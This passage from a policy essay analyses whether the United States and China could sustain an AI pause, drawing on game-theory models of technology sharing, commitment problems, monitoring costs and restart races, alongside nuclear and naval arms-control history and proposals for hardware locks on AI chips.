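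Parrack concludes that the United States can slow down without losing its real advantage, which is computing power rather than a few months of research. As AI improves, more compute will mean more AI researchers and workers. AEI's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026) adds that Washington would also need to make a serious effort to secure matching restraint from China. But Parrack's argument gives China a reason to refuse. If both countries froze their models and kept building data centres, China would fall further behind in computing power, which would matter most once the freeze ended.

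### Trading technology for restraint

An agreement between unequal countries can set different limits for each. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a pact in which the follower stops pursuing transformative AI, a breakthrough that decides the race, and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use civilian nuclear technology and checks that they are not building weapons.

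The model works as follows, with numbers from one of their examples and a discount factor of 0.95 a round.

1. Each country decides whether to do research, which costs it 1.
2. Research has a 40 percent chance of producing a discovery. It may also cause an accident that hurts both countries, at an average cost to each of 0.25.
3. A discovery that only one country has brings it 0.9 in every later round. Once both have it, each gets 0.45.
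4. Each discovery that advances the frontier has a 10 percent chance of being transformative AI, which ends the race. From then on the winner gains 1 a round and the loser loses 4.
5. If the race continues, the country ahead decides how much to share.

Under the pact, the follower does no research. Whenever the leader makes a discovery, it gives the follower one older discovery, so the gap between them stays constant. The leader keeps the last discovery for itself and wins. If the leader stops sharing or the follower starts researching, the pact ends permanently and each country goes back to racing for as long as it finds that worthwhile.

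The leader becomes certain of winning, the follower gets technology without paying for research, and both suffer fewer accidents. Whether these benefits are enough to sustain an agreement depends on how far ahead the leader is.

| How far the follower is behind | Does the follower keep the pact? | Does the leader keep it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 discovery | no | yes |
| 2 discoveries | yes | yes |
| 3 or more | yes | no |

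A follower one discovery behind has too good a chance of overtaking to give up. A leader three ahead has little fear of losing, so it prefers to withhold its discoveries. Withholding one raises its payoff by 0.45 a round, which has a present value of 8.55. If the follower had no chance of winning, the resulting race would reduce the leader's payoff by only about 6.4, through extra accidents and slightly faster progress by the follower.

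The follower would still race in that case, because it expects to gain more from research than it loses. A 40 percent chance of a discovery worth 8.55 is worth 3.42, while the research, including accidents, lowers its payoff by 1.25. Stafford and Trager use the term "Goldilocks effect" for this pattern, in which a pact is possible only when the gap is moderate.

If ordinary discoveries are worth less, a large gap prevents the race instead. If they were worth 0.3 a round instead of 0.9, research would return only 1.14, so a follower with no hope of winning would stop even without a pact. Stafford and Trager call this the Hopeless Laggard effect. If ordinary discoveries are valuable enough, no pact is possible, whatever the size of the gap.

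Higher stakes can help sustain the pact. When the loser's penalty falls from 4 to 1, the follower would keep the pact at any gap, but the leader would not keep it at any gap, because a leader will share only if it fears defeat.

The pact can also hold when monitoring is weak. For some parameter values, the follower gains nothing from research that the leader cannot observe, because the follower must pay for it and an accident could expose it. If the follower cannot see the leader's discoveries, the leader can share on a fixed schedule instead. But when the leader shares nothing, the follower cannot tell whether it is cheating or has made no recent discoveries.

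Paying the follower to stop racing can work, but it sometimes fails where sharing technology succeeds. Payments let the gap between the two grow until the follower is no longer a threat and the leader has no reason to pay. The follower would start racing before then, so the deal unravels, as cooperation does in a repeated game with a known last round. Sharing technology avoids this by keeping the follower close enough to retaliate.

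Stafford and Trager's historical case is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. The American and Soviet draft banned the spread of weapons, and the negotiators added guarantees of civilian nuclear cooperation after countries without weapons objected. Some of these countries could have built a bomb within a decade, which gave the superpowers a reason to make concessions. The historian Dane Swango disputes that Washington saw the treaty as a trade of civilian cooperation for a promise not to build weapons. Many of the countries that gave up nuclear weapons also had a superpower's protection, which China would not have in an AI agreement.

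The pact restrains only the follower and guarantees that the leader wins. If Beijing thinks American superintelligence would mean subjection, it is unlikely to accept the pact in exchange for better software. Nobody has measured the real gap in the model's units, but a country four to nine months behind may well think it is close enough to win.

Sharing looks more promising as compensation within an agreement that limits both countries. In the earlier example of lopsided terms, the minimum discount factors were one sixth for the United States and one half for China. If sharing moved half a point from the United States to China, both minimums would be one third.

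### What the United States could share

The leader would have to share something the follower values but that does not help it reach the frontier. Stafford and Trager suggest handing over all research up to a certain date. For AI models, the date would be hard to choose. China can already build models about as good as American ones from four to nine months earlier, so models older than that would be worth little to it, and newer ones could help it catch up.

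The United States could let Chinese users run its models on American servers without revealing how the models work. It could easily cut off this access after a breach, but Chinese developers could use the models' answers to train their own models, a method called distillation. Access also has the same weakness as money, because China would be no better able to race than before if the United States later withdrew it.

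Reports of accidents and results of safety tests are safer to share, and both countries would benefit from fewer accidents. American and Chinese nuclear laboratories similarly exchanged methods of securing nuclear material in the 1990s, until accusations of Chinese spying ended the programme. But some safety research can also make AI more capable. A method that keeps an AI agent on task makes the agent more valuable, and a test of hacking skill can also be used to train that skill.

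Narrow tools for medicine or disaster relief would carry less risk, and the *Qiushi* essay of November 2026 proposed starting cooperation in fields like these. But such tools are worth much less to China than advanced chips or a frontier model, so they could compensate China only for a small concession.

### Promises that a stronger country would not keep

Even terms that suit both countries today may not last if one expects to become much stronger. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) shows how this can cause a war that both sides know will be wasteful. The rising state would like to avoid war by promising to be generous later, but once it is stronger it will have no reason to keep the promise.

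Suppose two states divide something worth 1 every year. With a yearly discount factor of 0.95, the whole stream is worth 20. Either state can fight for all of it, but war destroys a fifth of its value. The rising state has a 30 percent chance of winning this year and a 70 percent chance from next year on.

- If the declining state fights now, it can expect 0.7 × 0.8 × 20 = 11.2.
- The rising state can offer it this year's 1 in full.
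- From next year, the rising state could get 11.2 by fighting, so it will not settle for less. That leaves at most 8.8 for the declining state, or 8.36 in today's value.

The best offer the declining state can believe is therefore 9.36. This is less than the 11.2 it can get by fighting, so it fights, although war destroys 4 that the two states could have shared. If the rising state's chance of winning were going to reach only 50 percent, the best believable offer would be 12.4, and there would be peace.

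In general, let M₁ and M₂ be what the rising and declining states could get by fighting now, M₁′ what the rising state could get by fighting next year, and B the value of the whole stream. Bargaining fails when:

δM₁′ − M₁ > B − (M₁ + M₂)

The left side measures the shift in power over one period, and the right side is what the two states save by not fighting. In the example, the shift is 5.84 and the saving is 4. States can therefore adjust to a gradual shift, but a large and sudden one may lead to war. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) finds a related pattern, in which races are usually more dangerous when a small lead makes victory much more likely.

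Powell's condition also covers coups and civil wars, so "fighting" can mean any wasteful way to secure a share, including an AI race. If the United States slowed down and China caught up, China might reject terms it had accepted while it was behind. China could promise to keep them, but Washington would have little reason to believe it and might prefer to race while still ahead.

The same problem arises if the United States pulls further ahead. AI that speeds up AI research would give the biggest boost to the country with the most compute. The United States could promise to share the benefits and respect China's independence, but with a decisive advantage it could break that promise without penalty. Beijing might therefore break the agreement, or sabotage American projects, before the United States gained that advantage. Beijing can fear that the United States will pull further ahead even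 as Washington fears that China will catch up, and either fear could end an agreement.

A verified freeze on models would reduce both fears while it lasted, but it would not stop the balance in chips from shifting. If the American advantage in chips doubled during the freeze, each year China would have less to gain from waiting. An agreement meant to last would therefore have to cover the growth of each side's compute as well as the models.

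### Naval ratios and nuclear parity

Rivals have sometimes accepted unequal limits. In the Washington Naval Treaty of February 1922, five powers limited their battleships. The United States and Britain could each keep 525,000 tons, and Japan 315,000, or 60 percent as much. Japan had wanted 70 percent. It accepted less partly because American shipyards could easily outbuild its own, and partly because the United States and Britain agreed not to build new fortifications on most of their islands in the western Pacific. American codebreakers had also read the Japanese government's instructions to its delegates, so the American negotiators knew the lowest ratio Japan would accept.

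The battleship limits held for more than a decade, but many Japanese naval officers saw the ratio as a humiliation. Their anger grew when a 1930 treaty applied a 60 percent ratio to heavy cruisers too. In December 1934, Japan gave notice that it would leave the Washington treaty, and the limits ended two years later. By then Japan had also seized Manchuria and its armed forces had gained power at home, so the ratio was only one cause, but it gave the treaty's opponents a simple grievance that the concessions in the Pacific did not remove.

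The Soviet Union refused to lock in an inferior position. In January 1964, when the United States had far more strategic nuclear missiles and bombers, President Johnson proposed a verified freeze on both. Moscow rejected the proposal and agreed to SALT I only after it had caught up. The later treaties set roughly equal limits.

China takes a similar view of nuclear weapons. It had about 600 warheads in 2025, compared with about 3,700 in the American military stockpile, and it says the countries with the largest arsenals must cut first. In August 2025, its foreign ministry called three-way disarmament talks with the United States and Russia neither reasonable nor realistic. The Shenzhen statement of November 2026 did not commit China to any limits either.

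China's disadvantage in compute is at least as large as its disadvantage in warheads, so it would probably object to a freeze on each side's stock of AI chips for the same reason. It might be more willing to limit AI models, where it is only months behind. An equal cap on training runs, set well below what both already use, would give the two countries formal parity. But the United States would be giving up the larger advantage and would want something in return.

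### Export controls as a bargaining term

Washington could offer to lift its controls on chip exports, which Stafford and Trager count as a way to share technology. The offer's value depends on whether the controls work, and analysts disagree about that. Chris McGuire argues in CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* that they do, and that the American lead is holding. The newsletter article *Where Are They Now* finds that the controls have not opened a significant gap between the two countries' best models.

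Beijing may also prefer independence to American chips. In January 2026, it issued a directive to block imports of Nvidia's H200, according to *Where Are They Now*, and officials told Chinese companies not to buy the chip unless necessary. An American offer to sell more chips would have been worth little that month. It may be worth more now, because the United States has since closed other routes. Parekh (2026) describes in *AI* how Washington and American AI companies simultaneously moved in November against smuggled chips, chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, and distillation. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* reports that the measures included a new Commerce Department rule.

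These restrictions also make an American proposal for a freeze look like another way to hold China back. Anthropic, one of the companies that have paused some training over safety, argues that limited compute keeps Chinese laboratories from catching up and that loopholes in the controls have helped them stay close. In February it accused three Chinese laboratories of using fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. A memo from Fudan University (2026) notes that the company used the same announcement to defend chip controls. Chinese officials who hear safety warnings and arguments for containment from the same source have reason to suspect that the warnings are meant to support containment.

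Washington could reduce this suspicion by stating in advance which controls it would relax in return for which verified limits. Renting China computing power in monitored data centres outside the country would be safer than selling it chips, which it could keep after breaking the agreement. The United States could approve a fixed amount each quarter while inspectors confirmed compliance, and stop after a breach. Small quarterly amounts would also keep each shift in power small, which under Powell's condition makes an agreement more likely to hold. China could still use the rented chips for permitted work and move its own to a secret project, so inspectors would have to keep track of both.

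## Deep restraint and the race to restart

An agreement can stop AI training, but it cannot take away a country's ability to start again. The more the two sides give up, the more it matters how fast each could rebuild. Strategists call this rebuilding "reconstitution" and have argued about its role in nuclear disarmament since the 1960s.

Schelling wrote about the problem in 1962 and returned to it in *A world without nuclear weapons?* (2009). Abolishing nuclear weapons would still leave people and laboratories able to make them. He compared a disarmed nuclear power to Switzerland, which does not really have an army but could have one tomorrow if it decided to today. The useful question about such a country is how many weapons it could build and how soon. The first two American bombs took about five years, but India, which had already built some, might need only a few weeks.

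Enough plutonium for a bomb would fit in a refrigerator's freezer, so Schelling expected responsible governments to hide some and to assume that others had too. If war seemed likely, each would hurry to rebuild. He concluded that "every crisis would be a nuclear crisis", because the first government to finish could bomb its rivals' laboratories or demand their surrender.

The writer Jonathan Schell had drawn the opposite conclusion from the same facts in his book *The Abolition* (1984). He argued that if several countries could rebuild within weeks, none could expect to keep a monopoly for long, so none would gain much by rebuilding first. His plan also allowed defences against a small hidden arsenal. McFarlane (1984) objected that the plan still relied on deterrence, and The New York Review of Books found that the book's conclusion all but negated its noble sentiments. Schell still held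 his view in a 2007 book, quoted in Mike the Mad Biologist's *Sunday Sermon* (2007), where he called the surviving know-how "as much a source of reassurance as it would be of danger".

The political scientist Charles Glaser doubted that such a balance would be stable. Cheating becomes more valuable as the permitted number of weapons falls, because ten hidden weapons hardly matter against a rival with a thousand but give their owner a monopoly against a rival with none. Rivals would also probably disarm only when relations were good and the weapons threatened them least. If relations later soured, they would face a race to rearm.

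Bollfrass (2009), in *Freezer Burn, Part II*, replied to Schelling that governments would weigh the costs before rebuilding. A few nuclear bombs can destroy cities but not defeat armies, and countries that had agreed to disarm would presumably have arranged a quick conventional response to any country that cheated. This argument holds only if a short monopoly is worth little. If a few months' lead in AI could be decisive, as Hendrycks and colleagues fear, restarting first would be much more tempting.

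### What survives an AI pause

| What survives | How it speeds up a restart | Could an agreement remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | training can resume as soon as operators reassign them | yes, by destroying them, but hidden chips would then matter more |
| Stored models | developers can continue from the last saved version | hardly, since a copy fits on a few hard drives |
| Staff | experienced teams can re-form | no, though skills fade if people change fields |
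| Knowledge | nobody has to rediscover methods that worked | no |

Glaser's point about small numbers applies to the first row. The 42,000 chips that China might hide in the earlier example are trivial compared with the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents in the United States. If both countries destroyed their declared chips, those 42,000 could form the largest AI cluster in the world.

AI also differs from nuclear weapons in that the means of rebuilding would normally keep growing during the pause, because companies would go on buying chips to serve customers. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team at the AI Futures Project wrote Plan A, warned in an interview with Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that a race after a failed deal could start with ten or even a hundred times as much compute as before.

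### How fast a follower could catch up

The economist Li Gan models this problem in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026). A leader and a follower pause together, with the follower six months behind. The follower can improve through its own research and through diffusion, which means learning from what the leader has already done.

The following numbers show how the two combine. Suppose the leader is 30 units ahead and stops. The follower's own research adds 1 unit a month, and diffusion closes 13 percent of the remaining gap each month, which is 3.9 units at first. At that combined pace, the follower would need about six months to catch up. But diffusion slows as the gap closes, because there is less left to learn, and in the end only the follower's own research counts. If *u* is the initial ratio of diffusion to own research, and *f* is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month,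 then:

catch-up time = ln(1 + *u*)/*f*

A leader that stops with a six-month lead stays ahead for ln(4.9)/0.13, or about 12 months, which is twice the length of its lead. Gan's full model, which also lets research speed up as AI improves, gives 12 months too, but only because Gan chose the parameters to match a judgement by the AI Futures Project. The full model's figure is therefore an assumption rather than a finding.

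Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that research speed grows with the square root of compute, so research speed doubles every year. If the follower secretly restarted on the first day of the pause, it would take 12 months to catch the frozen leader. It would take 8.61 months if it restarted after one year and 5.74 months if it restarted after two. The visible gap between the two countries' models would be the same throughout.

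### The price of deterrence

The response window *w* in Gan's model is the catch-up time minus the time the other side needs to restart. The main example sets the restart time at zero. For a breach by the leader, Gan simply assumes a 12-month window.

Gan calculates the payoffs by giving survival a value of 1 and sole control of advanced AI a further value of 4. The two countries split the 4 evenly unless one breaks away. The chance of a catastrophe that destroys both values is 10 percent if neither country races, 20 percent if one does and 40 percent if both do. Racing subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff and pausing subtracts 0.2.

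- T = 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2
- C = 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5
- R = 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0
- S = 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so the agreement needs monitoring. Suppose monitors discover breaches at an average rate of *m* a month. The chance that a breach goes unseen for the whole window is e^(−mw). An unseen breach earns T. If monitors find it in time, the other side restarts and both get R. Complying is at least as good as cheating when:

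C ≥ e^(−mw) × T + (1 − e^(−mw)) × R

Solving for *m* gives:

m ≥ ξ/w, where ξ = ln[(T − R)/(C − R)]

The quantity ξ (xi) measures how tempting a breach is. Here it is ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383. With a 12-month window, *m* must be at least 0.032. At that minimum, monitors would take 31 months on average to find a breach. This is enough because a 32 percent chance of discovery within the window makes cheating no better than complying. The required chance equals (T − C)/(T − R), the same fraction that set the minimum discount factor in the monthly game.

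Monitoring also has to cost each country no more than the agreement gains it. In the example, monitoring costs each country 27*m* and the agreement gains each C − R, or 1.5, so neither would accept an *m* above 1.5/27, or 0.0556. With *m* at that limit, the window has to be at least 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89 months.

| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Lowest *m* that deters | Average time to find a breach | Payoff after paying for monitoring | Better than racing (1.0)? |
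|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 31 months | 1.64 | yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 27 months | 1.49 | yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 22 months | 1.30 | yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 19 months | 1.04 | yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 15 months | 0.70 | no |

The window falls to 6.89 months at month 18.9. Monitors could still deter a breach after that, but monitoring would cost more than the agreement is worth.

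Deterrence of this kind gives little protection against a leader who cheats anyway, perhaps because he values victory more than is assumed in the model. At the minimum *m*, such a breach would succeed 68 percent of the time. Cutting that chance to 10 percent on the first day would take an *m* of 0.19, more than three times the level either country would accept.

### What changes the date

| Change to the example | Last month in which restraint holds |
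|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | never |
| The follower matches the leader's safety research | 25.5 |
| The injured side needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The leader would get 55 percent of control in an open race | 10.8 |

The proposed pause in the example lasts 36 months. If monitoring costs half as much, restraint holds until too little of the pause remains for a side that cheats to catch up.

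Matched safety research makes the agreement more valuable. In Gan's simulation, it cuts the risk of catastrophe under a 36-month mutual pause by about a third. Applying the same cut to the 10 percent risk in the example raises C from 2.5 to 2.6. Cheating becomes less tempting and both countries will pay more for monitoring, so a window of 5.44 months is enough. The term is attractive because both sides might want safety research anyway, although inspectors would have to check that the research did not also advance capabilities.

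The closer the two countries are in AI capability, the faster the follower could catch up. A follower six months behind with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months rather than 12, so deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. No agreement could start at the standard price of monitoring, but one could at half that price.

China may be closer to this case than Gan's main example suggests. In that example, the follower does only as much research of its own as 1.7 percent of the leader's compute would support. Wang and Parrack estimate that China has between a ninth and a seventh of America's compute. If China used it as productively as American laboratories do, its own research would run at a little over a third of the American speed. For similar cases, Gan finds that the last workable month falls between 2.5 and 8. Export controls could slow Chinese research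 and lengthen the window, but they would also make Beijing less willing to sign.

If the two countries' models are equally good, any secret advance immediately puts the country that cheats ahead. An agreement can then hold only if a small lead is not decisive. If a decisive lead takes 12 months of full-speed work, restraint lasts until month 12.4, but if it takes only six months, restraint never begins.

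The threat to restart is credible only while R is greater than S. If the risk of catastrophe when both race rose above 53 percent and the other numbers stayed the same, a country that discovered a breach would do better to stay paused and let its rival win. The payoffs would then follow the order T > C > S > R, as in the game of chicken, where each side wants to race if it expects the other to give way. Better monitoring would not help, because the country would not respond to a breach it discovered.

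This happens in Gan's model when the example uses the risks from the full simulation, which are 80 percent for a race and 2.3 percent for a 36-month mutual pause. No agreement can hold until month 6.1, when safety research has made a race survivable enough for the threat to race to be credible. Restraint then holds until month 10.4. If the risk of a race is only 28 percent, however, avoiding it is worth so little that the agreement fails almost at once. Fear of catastrophe made restraint easier in the models by Root and by Roussel and colleagues, but in Gan's model too much fear protects a cheater, because the other side's threat to race is not credible.

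All these dates depend on payoffs and monitoring costs that Gan chose for illustration. The model excludes false alarms and the risk that inspections expose military secrets, and it covers one decision at a time rather than a long relationship. Some of these omissions make agreement look too easy and others too hard.

More basically, a follower's breach might not win anything lasting. In Gan's simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the frozen leader. But even if the leader waits the full 36 months to restart, its research is so much faster that it is still first to reach AI that outperforms human scientists in every field, in month 39.6. The payoff of 3.2 therefore makes sense only if a temporary lead is useful in itself, for example in a cyberattack. If only the final breakthrough matters, this follower has little reason to cheat, though a follower with more compute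 might have more.

### The fear of being second

The condition m ≥ ξ/w assumes that each side expects the other to comply, but in a crisis neither would be sure. In *Arms and Influence*, excerpted in Isegoria's *The worst military confrontation* (2026), Schelling described how railways and army reserves shaped the outbreak of war in 1914. Once mobilisation had begun, it was hard and dangerous to stop. He wrote that the worst confrontation is one in which each side expects to win if it moves first and lose if it is slow.

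Gan's payoffs show how this fear could grow during a pause. Suppose *m* is 0.05 and both countries have the same response window. At the start, if China is complying, the United States can expect 2.5 from complying and 2.21 from cheating. If China has already restarted in secret, the United States can expect only 0.78 from complying and 1.0 from restarting too. The United States would therefore restart if it thought the chance that China had already restarted was above 57 percent.

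| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Suspicion at which restarting becomes the better choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 57% |
| 6 | 10.25 | 43% |
| 12 | 8.61 | 21% |

In the earlier example, one alarm raised Washington's estimate of the chance that China was cheating to 44 percent. That would not justify a restart when the pause began, but it would more than justify one a year later. Beijing could make the same calculation, and each side would also have to allow for the other's fear. Schell's balance of equal readiness therefore works only if both sides have time to check before they act.

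### Plan A's five-year pause

Plan A, which the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* calls "a recommendation, not a prediction", would require a much longer pause. In the scenario, the United States and China reach a deal in 2029 and raise a shared limit on AI capability until 2035, when it reaches the level of top human experts. They hold it there and use systems at that level to work on alignment, then go on to superintelligence in 2040. The project puts the chance of something like this happening at 5 to 20 percent.

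In Gan's simulation, 12 months of mutual restraint reduces the risk of catastrophe from 80 to 27 percent, and 24 months reduces it to 7 percent. These figures assume that the first country to finish also ends the danger from the other's project. If the other country continues its project, the risk is still 79 percent after a 24-month pause.

Five years is more than three times as long as restraint lasts in Gan's main example, and halving the cost of monitoring extends restraint to only a little over half of the five years. Plan A also calls for developers to publish nearly everything about how they train their models, so that other companies and countries can catch up. This would help safety researchers and make power less concentrated, but it would also make the United States and China near equals.

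The next table uses Gan's formula for equal rivals to show how much compute growth then matters. It considers a secret project that would need 12 months to gain a decisive lead if it began on the first day. The last column compares the monitoring needed after five years with the most monitoring that both countries would pay for in the main example.

| Compute during the pause | Window after 2 years (months) | Window after 5 years (months) | Monitoring needed after 5 years |
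|---|---|---|---|
| doubles every 6 months | 3.9 | 0.5 | 13 times the limit |
| doubles every year | 6.5 | 2.4 | 2.8 times |
| doubles every 2 years | 8.7 | 5.3 | 1.3 times |
| does not grow | 12 | 12 | 0.6 times |

Plan A would use tradable compute quotas to limit growth to one doubling a year. If compute itself doubled at that rate, the agreement would still fail this test unless monitoring cost about a third of what Gan assumes. Because Gan's cost figure is invented, the comparison between rows is more useful than any single pass or fail result.

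The test is also too harsh on Plan A in one respect. Gan's cheat secretly runs its whole normal programme, whereas a cheat under Plan A would have only the chips it had hidden. If those were 1.5 percent of its compute and it could not add to them, its research would run at about 12 percent of the usual speed under Gan's square-root rule. A project that needed a year with all the chips would then need about eight. The AI Futures Project's estimate is somewhat longer, at more than a decade. Any published methods the hidden project could borrow would shorten the eight years.

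The greater danger under Plan A may be that a government openly breaks the agreement. It could expel the inspectors and take over its monitored data centres and their chips. Its rival would know at once and could do the same, so neither would gain much of a head start. But the resulting race would be far faster than the one they had avoided in 2029. Astral Codex Ten treats a collapse of the deal as the biggest risk of going too slowly, citing New START and the Iran nuclear agreement.

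Kokotajlo's answer is to make the growth in compute reversible. If the deal broke down, the data centres built since it began would be destroyed, returning both sides roughly to where they started. This would make the restart much slower, but someone has to carry out the destruction. A government responsible for destroying its own data centres might refuse. If each could instead destroy the other's, the one that acted first in a crisis might keep its own and win. Schelling similarly worried that storing nuclear warheads apart from their missiles would give an enemy more ways to disable them. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* raises the related objection that Plan A lacks actual procedures for making decisions.

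### Slowing the restart

A limit on chip growth avoids the problem of destroying data centres, because the extra chips are never made. Inspectors could enforce it at the few factories that make advanced chips. The limit would be expensive, because the same chips run ordinary AI services, and Plan A relies on those services to make people rich during the slowdown.

A longer pause strengthens the case for a strict limit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a pause that could last decades, built up in stages. By the same formula, even a doubling every two years would shrink a 12-month window to less than two weeks after 20 years. The draft's low cap on training runs and its limits on algorithm research would partly offset this.

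Another approach is to build the rules into the chips. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes a small extra processor on each AI chip that would report what the chip had done and could restrict what it did next. A tamper-resistant enclosure would protect the chip and the processor, and would disable the chip if anyone tried to break in.

Neither country would trust a lock that the other had designed alone. They could design one together and justify every choice to each other. Or each could build its own version of the extra processor, and every chip would carry both and shut down if their outputs disagreed. A hidden weakness in one processor would then not be enough to unlock the chip. Doubling the hardware might raise the added cost from 5 to 10 percent of the chip's price. Each country could build the outer enclosures that protect its rival's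 chips, since it would want them to be strong.

Inspectors would also have to watch the factories. If they took apart one in every thousand finished devices, they would have a 63 percent chance of catching a batch of 1,000 tampered devices. But a single unlocked device might be enough to steal a powerful model, and older chips without locks would still need tracking.

Locks on chips would reduce the gain from breaching first only if the injured side could remove its own locks faster than the cheat could break them. Suppose breaking the locks takes three months. At month 24 of Gan's example, the cheat would then need 8.74 months to catch up instead of 5.74, which is above the critical value of 6.89. But if the injured side also needs three months to unlock its chips, the response window returns to 5.74 months. A joint body could speed up the injured side's response by issuing a release code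 once inspectors confirm a breach, but it would need safeguards against false accusations and against a government that wanted an excuse to restart. Even if both sides needed the same time to remove their locks, the delay would slow the race that followed and give both governments a few more months to stop it.
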